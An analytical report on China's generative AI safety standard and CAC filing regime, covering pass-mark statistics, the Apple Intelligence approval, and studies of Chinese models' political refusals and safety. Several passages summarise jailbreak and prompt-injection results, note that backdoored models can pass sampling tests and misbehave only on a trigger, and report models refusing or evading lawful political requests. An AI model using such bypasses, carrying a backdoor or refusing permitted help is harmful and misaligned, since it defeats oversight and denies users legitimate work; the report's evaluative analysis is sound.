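The text went through four public versions in eighteen months. TC260 released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), on 11 October 2023, less than two months after the Interim Measures took effect. It published the finished technical document, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. A draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), followed on 17 May. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) reported that the public could comment on the draft until 22 July. The authorities issued the final national standard on 25 April 2025 and gave companies until 1 November to prepare.

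All four versions have the same 5% limit for data sources, the same samples and pass rates for training data, and the same 90% pass mark and two refusal rates. The numbers of keywords (10,000), test questions (2,000) and risks (31) also stayed the same. The versions differ in how firmly they impose these numbers and in several related rules.

| | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | Draft national standard, May 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
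|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% pass mark | Main text | Main text | Reference appendix | Main text |
| Size of keyword list and question banks | "Shall" | "Should" | Reference appendix | Reference appendix |
| Unfiled foundation models | No development with them | No services based on another company's unfiled model | No rule | No rule |
| Supply chain for chips and software | No rule | Assessment required | Assessment required | No rule |
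| After an important model update | Assess again and file again | Assess again | Assess again | Assess again |
| Users who keep entering harmful content | No rule on suspension | Suspend after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets and announces a limit | Provider sets and announces a limit |

The quantities for keywords and test questions did not change between the first two versions, as Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* notes, but the wording became softer. The 2023 draft used "shall" for these quantities, while TC260-003 used "should", and under its rules a provider's failure to meet a "should" provision did not affect the overall conclusion.

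TC260 also dropped some demands that no developer could have met. The 2023 draft required that generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", but from TC260-003 onwards, providers only have to take technical measures to reduce errors.

The 2023 draft banned even research and development with unfiled foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for particular products. TC260-003 narrowed the ban to public services, but Geopolitechs expected that strict enforcement would still hurt the many Chinese start-ups that built on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The national standard has no such rule, but this may make little practical difference because anyone who runs a foundation model for the public now has to file it.

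The change to the rule on updates matters more. The 2023 draft would have required providers to file again after an important update, but every later version requires only a new assessment that the provider organises itself. This may help explain why providers so seldom file changes, since a company can follow the standard by testing its new model internally and keeping the results.

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is also more permissive than TC260-003 about blocked information, because it no longer separately bans training on material that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies. It omits TC260-003's sentence on long-term risks, but adds requirements for models on users' devices and for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input switches on. Question banks must now cover every language that a service supports, so a provider can no longer test a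 multilingual chatbot only in Chinese. The assessment appendix, a short list of sample sizes and pass marks in TC260-003, now gives a procedure for nearly every requirement.

### What a 90% pass mark can detect

To pass, a model may fail on at most 100 of 1,000 sampled outputs. The test's reliability depends on how often the model fails in general. If each output has the same probability of failing, independently of the others, the number of failures in the sample follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. The chance of passing is then the probability of 100 or fewer failures.

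| True failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 outputs | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 80 | 99% |
| 9% | 90 | 88% |
| 10% | 100 | 53% |
| 11% | 110 | 17% |
| 12% | 120 | 3% |

The test works well for common faults. A model that errs 8% of the time passes about 99 times in 100, and one that errs 12% of the time passes only about 3 times in 100. The result depends on chance only for models close to the limit. The refusal test is less precise because it uses 300 questions, but it still separates good models from bad ones. A model that wrongly answers 3% of the questions it should refuse passes about 98 times in 100, while one that wrongly answers 8% passes about 3 times in 100.

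The test is much weaker at detecting rare faults. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 outputs, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1,000 is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10%. Even if it appeared once, the model would still pass with a score of 99.9%.

Even if a tester finds no failures in 1,000 outputs, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. The tester would need to check about 30,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs. If that rate held in ordinary use, a chatbot would produce about 100 of these failures a day when giving a million daily answers.

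A pass rate measures frequent faults, so even a very high score cannot show that a rare dangerous behaviour is absent. This matters more when a single failure can do more harm. A provider can apologise and retrain a chatbot that makes an offensive remark once in 10,000 answers, but if the chatbot gives out working instructions for a biological weapon at the same rate, one answer could be enough for a disaster.

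The much larger question banks that the Wall Street Journal described would solve part of this problem. A provider that ran all 20,000 questions would have an 86% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once, and with 70,000 questions the chance would be 99.9%. This works only if the questions resemble the requests that cause the failure. Thousands of questions about party history would reveal little about a model's knowledge of toxins. Testers would also need a rule that a single severe failure fails the model, and the Basic Requirements have no such rule for a model's answers.

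Some dangerous behaviours also don't occur at random, so asking more ordinary questions wouldn't help to find them. A model with a backdoor might answer every test question safely and misbehave only when it receives a specific input. The national standard requires providers to check their models for backdoors regularly and to remove any they find, for instance by fine-tuning. But under Appendix B, assessors only have to look for a detection plan and records of its use. They don't have to test the provider's method by planting a backdoor in a copy of the model and checking whether the method detects it.

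## How the review makes a voluntary standard a condition of launch

The Basic Requirements, a formally voluntary standard, set a 90% pass rate for a chatbot's test questions. No Chinese law requires that rate, but a provider that ignores the standard will have trouble getting a filing number, and a public service without one risks removal from the market. Five links connect the standard to the launch, and only the first rests entirely on binding law.

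| Link | What it rests on | Where a provider has room |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to carry out an assessment | Written law: Article 17 of the Interim Measures | Only by staying outside the scope of the Measures |
| Self-assessment report that follows the standard | Mostly practice, with some support in the 2018 assessment rules | Other methods or equivalent measures, if it can justify them |
| Official tests of the model | Practice | Requirements that officials can't check through a test account |
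| A number that officials can withhold | Practice, in tension with the written filing rules | Revising the model and trying again |
| Demand for the number from third parties | Partly rules, partly commercial caution | Business customers and foreign markets |

### From the duty to the report

The Interim Measures don't mention the Basic Requirements (TC260-003), which TC260 first published in draft almost two months after the Measures took effect. TC260 made the connection in the document's general provisions. In CSET's translation, they say that a provider going through the filing should assess its service by the document's method and submit the resulting report. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, described TC260-003 as a clear standard for the assessment in Article 17 of the Measures.

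A standards committee can't create a legal duty by writing one into a technical document, though, and the national standard that replaced TC260-003 is worded more modestly. In its introduction and scope, the State Administration for Market Regulation presents it as support for filing and registration and as a "reference" for regulators, but doesn't tell providers to submit a report that follows it. The best legal argument for linking the standard to the review is still the 2018 assessment rules, which require providers to check their measures against laws, rules "and standards". In practice, providers follow the standard because lawyers advise it and officials expect it.

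A provider can depart from the standard and still report honestly. Under TC260-003, it could justify an equivalent measure or admit that it met the requirements only in part, and the document did not require officials to reject such a report. The national standard's main chapters contain no clause allowing this, but its test methods are only for reference, so a provider could propose a different way to measure the 90% pass rate.

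Both versions also allow for specialised models. The provider of a tax assistant, for example, can leave Chinese history out of the questions its model should answer, as long as it adds the subject to the questions the model should refuse.

Providers cannot depart from other parts of the standard, because those parts repeat binding law. A provider needs a legal basis for using personal information and must label AI-generated content whether or not it follows the Basic Requirements. The Basic Requirements mention labels in a single line. A mandatory national standard on labelling took effect on 1 September 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's online guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

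### From the test to the number

No published rule requires officials to test models against the Basic Requirements, and the authorities don't disclose what they test. The industry insiders who spoke to Bit Wise in 2024 agreed only that content control would be central. Officials can therefore ask harder questions than the standard suggests, or overlook a shortfall that seems minor.

Testing probably enforces the standard's rules on model output much better than its rules on training data. With a test account, officials can see what a model answers, what it refuses and what its filters catch. But to check whether the provider rejected every website with more than 5% harmful content, or whether its staff examined 4,000 items of training data, they depend on documents the provider wrote. A provider that screened its data poorly but trained its model to refuse reliably might well pass. CSET's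 editors, in a note on their translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's text, call it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when competition is fierce and models change quickly, and their doubt seems most justified for the rules on data.

Officials' main leverage is their ability to withhold the filing number, although the written basis for doing so is weak. The rules on recommendation algorithms, to which Article 17 refers, require the CAC to grant a filing within 30 working days if the documents are complete. After generative AI arrived, however, regulators withheld their acceptance until they "felt satisfied with the safety and security of the models", according to Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. At first, companies and officials worked out informally what was safe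 enough. The draft standard of October 2023 then gave specific tests and percentages.

The CAC was deciding which models could launch before it had a standard to apply. On 31 August 2023 it cleared 11 companies, including Baidu, SenseTime and Baichuan, to open their services, according to legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TC260 published the first draft of the standard about six weeks later. The standard therefore gets its practical force from the filing number, which officials could also withhold from companies that fail to meet some other document.

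Other regulators and businesses make it hard to operate without a filing number. Phones need a network access licence from the industry ministry, and the ministry's records for one Apple phone now include the filing numbers of its AI models, according to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026). Financial regulators require external model deployments to be on file with the CAC, the privacy association IAPP reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. App stores must verify compliance before they list a service, according to *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), but the paper mentions this duty alongside new rules for AI companions, so it may not cover every chatbot.

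A company can avoid some of this pressure by choosing its customers. Bit Wise thought some developers might concentrate on business clients, or launch abroad first while they waited for a result in China. Neither option helps a company whose product is a chatbot for Chinese consumers.

### Registration or licence?

Lawyers and China specialists disagree about whether the filing is a form of registration or a licence. The Basic Requirements are close to binding if the filing works as a licence, but closer to advice on how to fill in a form if it is a registration. Bit Wise presented Zhang and Sheehan as having reached "essentially opposite conclusions". In the quoted passage, Zhang reported lawyers' observation that many AI companies now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, "instead of obtaining a license" before launch. Sheehan wrote that regulators had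 begun to treat registration more like a licensing regime.

Zhang and Sheehan disagree less than these quotations suggest. Zhang calls China the first and only country to mandate a licensing requirement for launching generative AI services. Her remark about local offices describes an easing of that requirement since late 2023, which she bases on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong that December. She and Sheehan therefore agree that the system began as a licensing system, but differ on whether it still was one a few months later.

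Later evidence favours Sheehan on the full filing. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024, after Zhang's interviews, still described repeated rounds of testing and adjustment. According to 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026), the CAC also states in its November 2026 notice that services complete their filings at the national office and that local offices handle only the registration of applications.

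Zhang's description fits application registration much better, though not perfectly, because registration today doesn't require a security assessment report. The lawyers she interviewed may have seen an early form of this lighter route, or a brief period when local offices handled more of the work.

Chinese administrative law complicates the formal status of the filing. The Administrative Licensing Law, in force since 2004, defines a licence as permission to carry out a specific activity, which an agency grants on application and after examination. In practice, the full filing resembles such a licence. But under Articles 14 to 17 of the law, only national laws, State Council regulations and decisions and, within limits, local legislation can create a licence. Departmental rules such as the Interim Measures can't. The Measures themselves also treat filings and licences separately. Article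 17 requires a filing, while Article 23 requires providers to obtain any licence that a law or administrative regulation calls for.

In a January 2022 notice on the national list of administrative licences, the State Council's General Office also told agencies not to use filings as a substitute for licences. If an agency makes people wait for approval before they may act, and the requirement isn't on the list, it counts as a disguised licence even if the agency calls it a filing. The agency must then stop the practice, change it or give it a proper legal basis. The generative AI filing, as lawyers describe it, appears to fit this definition. A provider would still struggle to use this argument, because the CAC is formally a party body and companies have little experience of challenging it in court.

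Whether the review is legally a licence or a filing affects how officials must treat an applicant. For an ordinary licence, the agency must decide within 20 working days, not counting time spent on expert tests, and can extend the deadline by ten. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal or sue. A provider waiting for a generative AI filing can also have to wait for approval before it launches, but without these protections. It has no guaranteed decision date and may never receive a formal refusal.

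The absence of published refusals is poor evidence for either author. Refusals would be rare in a simple registry, which accepts any complete form, and also in a demanding review if officials sent weak models back for more work, as they seem to do. The lack of a deadline is better evidence, and it supports Sheehan, because officials who were only recording documents would have little reason to hold a complete application for months.

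Zhang's wider argument, that the requirement has not significantly impeded large AI companies, is easier to defend. The first approvals came about two weeks after the Measures took effect, and more than 40 models and applications had permission by January 2024. That month, Baidu's founder, Robin Li, counted 238 large language models in China, of which only about 40 had approval. Many of the others may never have applied, so the review could control who launches and still approve most serious applicants eventually.

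In a later paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Sheehan and Scott Singer call the years from 2022 to early 2025 a "Catch-Up Era", in which Beijing loosened restrictions to help the economy. They are describing AI policy as a whole, and their view is compatible with Sheehan's earlier account of the filing, since officials can keep a licensing procedure while making it easier to pass.

A national AI law could give the procedure a firmer basis. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A model law from scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes licences for high-risk AI activities. Its drafters evidently thought such a system needed a statute, even though the CAC already runs something similar for public services.

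### What happens to services without a filing

Chinese authorities were removing chatbots from the market before the filing existed. By February 2023 they had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, either directly or through other companies' apps. That summer, shortly before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese app store under orders. Zhang cites both episodes as early responses to ChatGPT. In each case the authorities acted through large platforms, so they did not have to pursue each developer.

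Since then the CAC has mostly dealt with unfiled services through campaigns. In April 2025 it announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and its list of targets began with products that offered generated content to the public without a filing or registration. In June it reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, but that figure includes other violations, so it doesn't show how many products lacked a filing. Late that year the CAC's Shanghai office carried out special enforcement actions to bring generative AI companies into compliance, according to *China TMT* (2025), an update from the law firm Bird & Bird. The campaign that began in April 2026 again targeted unfiled products in its first phase.

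Officials don't seem to pursue all unfiled services equally. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down such services in enforcement sweeps, particularly those that have many users or generate illegal content. A small app that causes no trouble probably has a fair chance of escaping attention, at least between sweeps. When officials find an unfiled service, they may just tell the company to complete the missing procedure, as they did with the company that wrongly relied on its supplier's filing.

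In the harshest case that Yin and colleagues describe, the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, faced criminal prosecution over pornographic content the AI had generated. Because the alleged crime concerned the content, the case isn't evidence that a company's managers risk prison just for failing to file, though a review before launch might have exposed the problem.

Fines matter less than the threat of a takedown, since the Interim Measures set none and those in the older algorithm rules are low. A takedown harms a popular service far more than a fine would, because the service loses users and revenue while its competitors stay online. The threat is weaker for a developer who can reopen the same app under a new name. The filing requirement, and therefore the standard, probably constrains large and well-known companies most.

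The CAC has begun to add checks that services can trigger after launch as they grow. DLA Piper reports that on 10 April 2026 the CAC issued measures, effective 15 July, on "humanised" interactive services, which simulate a personality and engage users emotionally. According to Yin and colleagues, companion services that reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, must now undergo a security assessment.

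### Apple Intelligence as a test case

Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers, in June 2024. In early December 2026, users in mainland China were still waiting for the public release. Apple had strong commercial reasons to launch sooner, so the case is useful for judging how much the filing can delay a product.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple announces the service |
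| October 2024 | First features appear, in US English |
| February 2025 | Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirms a partnership for China |
| April 2025 | Apple adds Simplified Chinese |
| 16 June 2025 | Apparent date inside Apple's Chinese filing number |
| July 2026 | The CAC lists the service for iPhones |
| 4 November 2026 | Apple opens a test version to developers in China |
| 9 November 2026 | Shanghai's cyberspace office announces the filing for tablets and laptops |
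| December 2026 | Planned public release on iPhones, with iOS 27.3 |

About 25 months passed between the announcement and the CAC notice that Sellers (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence has been registered for use in China*. The filing can't account for all of that time, because Apple had no confirmed Chinese partner for the first eight months and no Chinese-language version for the first ten.

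Apple looked for a Chinese partner partly because of the rules. Outside China, Apple Intelligence can pass some requests to ChatGPT, which has no Chinese filing. TC260-003, then in use, ruled out services built on another company's unfiled model. Apple's partners are Baidu and Alibaba, according to *Apple Intelligence Finally Gets Regulatory Approval In China* (Tate, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen model will support some functions of Siri, the writing tools and Visual Intelligence, which interprets images, according to *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (EconoTimes, 2026).

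Apple could have used the lighter application registration if its product had only called Qwen, but it completed a full filing through a Shanghai subsidiary. The full filing is consistent with an August 2026 Reuters report that Apple had trained its own language model for China with Alibaba's support, as relayed by 凤凰网's *Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026).

Apple's filing number is a clue to the later delay. According to China Daily, it contains the digits 20250616. Two Alibaba models on the same phone have numbers containing 20241009 and 20230901. These look like dates, although the CAC hasn't publicly explained them. If Apple's digits are the date officials accepted its application, the review took about 13 months, compared with an average of two months for filings in Beijing. If they are the date Apple passed the technical review, the CAC waited about a year before listing the service.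 In either case, the search for a partner didn't cause the delay, because Alibaba had already confirmed its role.

Trade politics may explain much of the delay. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up applications from Apple and Alibaba because of tensions between China and the United States. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the CAC gave no public reason. The explanation is still plausible, because a procedure without a deadline lets officials delay a product for reasons unrelated to its safety, and the applicant has no formal refusal to challenge.

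A technical explanation is also possible. The national standard took effect in November 2025, after the date that Apple's number appears to contain, and its new requirements for models on users' devices may have forced Apple to redesign part of its software. But there is no public evidence that Apple's model failed a test, so the case is better evidence of the power to withhold a number than of the force of the Basic Requirements.

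The filing accounts for even less of the delay after July 2026. Apple had its iPhone listing by then but planned the public release for December, in a scheduled operating system update. The ministry's records for the iPhone Duo, Apple's first foldable phone, show a licence renewal on 29 September that added the models' filing numbers. So at least some of these months went to other paperwork and Apple's preparations.

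Apple needed a further filing for tablets and laptops. About four months after the iPhone listing, Shanghai's cyberspace office announced that Apple had completed it, and described the devices as two new "application scenarios" for the service. The iPhone listing therefore covered a particular use of the service as well as the technology behind it. Apple had said that support for other platforms would follow the necessary approvals, and in November it still hadn't given a launch date for either type of device, according to EconoTimes.

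## What the review has changed in Chinese models

Companies have a strong reason to tune their models to the Basic Requirements, because the CAC can withhold a filing number from a model that performs badly. The effect should be clearest on political questions, which the standard weights most heavily and which officials can easily ask through a test account. It should be weak or absent on cyberattacks and weapons, which aren't among the standard's 31 risks. Researchers have tested Chinese models in both areas.

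### Refusals on political questions

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had individually blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They used both Chinese and English, except with Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

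| Model | Year | Refusal rate in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% |

When the Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less, and some were wrong more often. Between 8% and 22% of their responses missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. The Basic Requirements set no pass mark for accuracy, so the test gives a provider little reason to replace an evasive answer with a correct one.

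The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive topics. The standard's two refusal tests should produce roughly this pattern, because they require a model to refuse some questions and answer others on related subjects. The boundary is imprecise, though. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, and Pan and Xu suspect it did so because of nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

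Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a more controlled method. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, one set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place, for a total of 216 prompts. The versions differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

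When asked in English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference. Four American models refused far fewer requests, but they also refused more of those set in China (22.9%) than of the others (almost none).

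The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to mobilise others, compared with 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They even refused requests to organise in support of the government more often than requests that only criticised it (53.7% versus 41.7%). Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective, since they also refuse many requests that only express criticism.

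Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the Chinese models in Chinese. The effect of organising was almost the same, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other countries fell from 62 percentage points to about 20. One reason is that the models evaded more requests without refusing them, for example by directing the user to official channels. These evasions made up 23% of political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting only refusals therefore understates how often a Chinese user fails to get help. An evasive answer would usually pass the standard's main test, because it contains none of the listed risks.

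A broader comparison in the same paper is less conclusive. Liu and colleagues matched 58 harmful political requests with 58 harmful requests on other subjects. The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 points larger for the political requests. But with only eight models, that difference could easily arise by chance, and it disappeared when they left out two of the American models. The experiment with place names is better evidence because it compares each model with itself.

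The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when answering in Chinese and 7% in English. This fits the results on evasion if models more often repeat official positions in Chinese and more often decline to answer in English.

### Training or filters

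A chatbot on a company's website combines a model with filters, while an open-weight download includes only the model. If the downloaded model also refuses political questions, it must have learned to do so from its data or from deliberate training by the developer. If only the website chatbot refuses, the cause is a filter, which the company can apply just to the Chinese market.

The best test would put the same questions to a hosted service and to the same model's downloaded weights. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues did this. Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, but when they tried the models by hand, they saw services end and delete whole conversations. Consumer products may therefore censor more than the refusal rates in the table suggest.

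Some of the censorship clearly comes from filters. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* describes how the security company Qihoo 360 showed its keyword filter at the launch of its model. It also recommends downloaded models to researchers as a less censored alternative. But downloaded models still have political restrictions. According to Just Security, a Chinese model running on a user's own hardware may still deny that the Tiananmen Square massacre happened.

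Research on open-weight models somewhat supports the idea that restrictions are inside the model. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 refused questions sensitive in China but answered comparable ones about France. Liu and colleagues also found that a pair of small open-weight models had a higher refusal rate for China (36.8%) than for foreign countries (22.2%). But one of the two was Meta's Llama, so the combined figure is weak evidence about Chinese training.

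These restrictions don't always carry over to a new model built from an old one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek open-weight model whose answer reported no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Researchers trained a second model on the first one's outputs, and its answer was that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

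The market a Chinese model is built for also seems to affect its political answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and rated how positive the descriptions were. The Chinese models split into two groups, one with a domestic focus and one with an international focus. A company's nationality alone therefore doesn't determine how its model treats politics, though the split could come from different training data as well as from compliance with Chinese rules.

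### Cyberattacks, weapons and jailbreaks

Tests on dangerous requests give a much more mixed picture. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safeguards). But it never refused during ten tasks in which it worked step by step to turn a software flaw into a usable attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

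The comparison isn't entirely fair to Z.ai. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with the filters included in their public versions. Z.ai's own service might have refused more requests. But anyone who downloads the weights gets the version CAISI tested, and can also remove its remaining safeguards.

A second assessment avoids part of this problem. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint project of CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, appeared on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the model's weights, so the testers probably used a hosted version, though not necessarily the one that Chinese consumers use. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from developing software exploits or attacking a simulated company network, and it completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one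 of ten attempts. The best American models were considerably more capable, but the testers had switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results can't show whose public product is safer.

CAISI also works for a government that competes with China in AI. When CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, its parent agency, NIST, quoted the US commerce secretary as saying the report showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in the evaluation, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert it from a user's task. The political framing is a reason to look for other testers, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

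Independent tests also found serious weaknesses. FAR.AI, a research organisation, attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test* (2026) with requests about cyberattacks, terrorism and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Attackers with little skill got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area. A public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Terrorism is on the standard's risk list, so the review is supposed to cover it.

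TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that other Chinese models did far better in one test by the AI governance company Holistic AI. The table shows each model's share of safe responses and the share of jailbreak attempts it resisted.

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B Instruct | 94% | 84% |
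| Qwen QwQ 32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | 81% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 | over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | over 99% | 97% |

The Chinese models differ much more under attack than in the general safety test. Their developers all work under the same launch rules, so those rules evidently don't guarantee a common level of resistance. The standard has no separate pass mark for jailbreaks, so a provider can meet its targets with a model that refuses direct questions but answers disguised ones.

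Even the political restrictions are easy to get around. Liu and colleagues used an automated search to reword political requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models then complied in 74.5% of cases. The restrictions affect what ordinary users see, but they won't stop someone willing to try dozens of versions of a request.

### The shortage of public results

Chinese developers seldom publish safety results of their own. In October 2026 the California research firm SemiAnalysis released a count of 857 models, covering 2021 to 15 September 2026, from nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of the models. Nine models, or 1.1% of the 857,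 had a result at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

According to SecurityLab, a Russian computer security news site, the original analysis found that another 16 models had a result published after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Of the nine results available at launch, four covered how safely the model behaved and only three included checks on cyberattacks or biological risks. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of these risks. This fits Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which describes Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers.

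Companies may have tested the other models without publishing the results. Those that completed a filing gave the CAC a self-assessment report with results for their model, but the CAC doesn't publish these reports. Some of the 857 models also never needed a filing, because the count starts two years before the filing existed and includes every kind of release. Still, the count shows that the review has not led to much public disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether a model's private results were good.

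Some Chinese research on severe risks is public. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested a range of models against warning thresholds it called yellow lines. None crossed the line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research, but the lab could not rule out that most had crossed it for biological and chemical risks. This research was separate from the filing, so the results didn't determine whether any of the models could launch.

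Chinese rules may have improved company practice in ways that these tests don't measure. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) thought Chinese companies had a stronger baseline of accountability than Western ones on some indicators, because China has binding rules on labelling and incident reporting as well as voluntary national standards. However, no Chinese company reached the top three overall.

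### Separating the filing from other causes

Chinese models restrict political content more than American ones, but this doesn't prove that the filing is the reason, because the two groups differ in their data, training methods and customers as well as their regulation. Isolating the filing's effect would require a comparison with similar Chinese chatbots that launched without a review. Almost none exist, because every public service is supposed to go through the procedure. Services that avoid it are likely to be small, hidden or intended for other markets, and would make a poor comparison.

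Chinese internet companies had to censor political content long before 2023. Officials made them responsible for what appeared on their platforms and could fine them or shut them down. A company such as Baidu would therefore probably restrict its chatbot even if the CAC abolished the filing requirement.

Training data is another possible cause. Years of censorship have removed accounts of many events from the Chinese internet, and official media supply much of the remaining text. A model can learn these gaps and official opinions without any instruction from its developer. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus, which were not developed under China's filing system, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English.

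Data alone probably can't explain the whole gap. If it did, the language of the question should matter more than the origin of the model. But Pan and Xu found that each model refused only somewhat more often in Chinese, while the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger. Liu and colleagues consider two other explanations, which their experiments can't distinguish: developers may block more than necessary because they don't know exactly what officials will punish, or training against other kinds of harm may make a model more likely to refuse political questions too.

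ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study from before the Interim Measures took effect, had by far the lowest refusal rate of the four. This could mean that the Measures made later models refuse more, but one early model is weak evidence, and ChatGLM's academic origins may also have made it more open.

The dates give less support to the idea that the *standard* caused the refusals. Baichuan already refused 60% of the questions and Ernie Bot 32% in 2023, before TC260 published the final Basic Requirements in February 2024. DeepSeek, tested in 2025, refused 36%. The standard may therefore have quantified restrictions that companies had already adopted under the law and informal pressure. It could still have made those restrictions more uniform, or stopped companies from relaxing them as competition increased.

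The most direct evidence of official influence comes from the CAC's account of the 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which Pan and Xu quote. The CAC reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 and another company had improved their blocking of politically sensitive and pornographic content. Regulators have an interest in reporting success, but the lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise also described companies repeatedly tuning their models before launch in response to official demands.

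The CAC could answer much of the question with records it already has. For models that failed a provincial test and passed a later one, it could compare the two sets of answers. Researchers could make a similar comparison if a company let them test a public chatbot alongside an otherwise identical internal version, which doesn't need a filing.

### Where the review probably works

The filing most likely helps keep political restrictions in place in public chatbots and gives companies a reason to fix obvious failures before launch. It is most likely to work when officials know what they want, can ask for it directly and can recognise a bad answer. How much it adds to older censorship law is unknown.

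The rules on training data appear to have had less effect. In December 2026 the cybersecurity bureau of China's Ministry of Public Security published results from a year of inspections of registered AI models and services. *China's Police Found Training-Data Problems at Over 60% of the AI Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the inspected companies had problems with how they obtained, labelled or used training data. More than 200 services also failed to implement China's general grading scheme for network security.

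The bureau didn't disclose how many companies it inspected or how serious the problems were, and the police may have focused on companies they already suspected. The figure still suggests that registration doesn't guarantee compliance with the data rules, which is unsurprising because officials check the data mainly through the provider's own documents.

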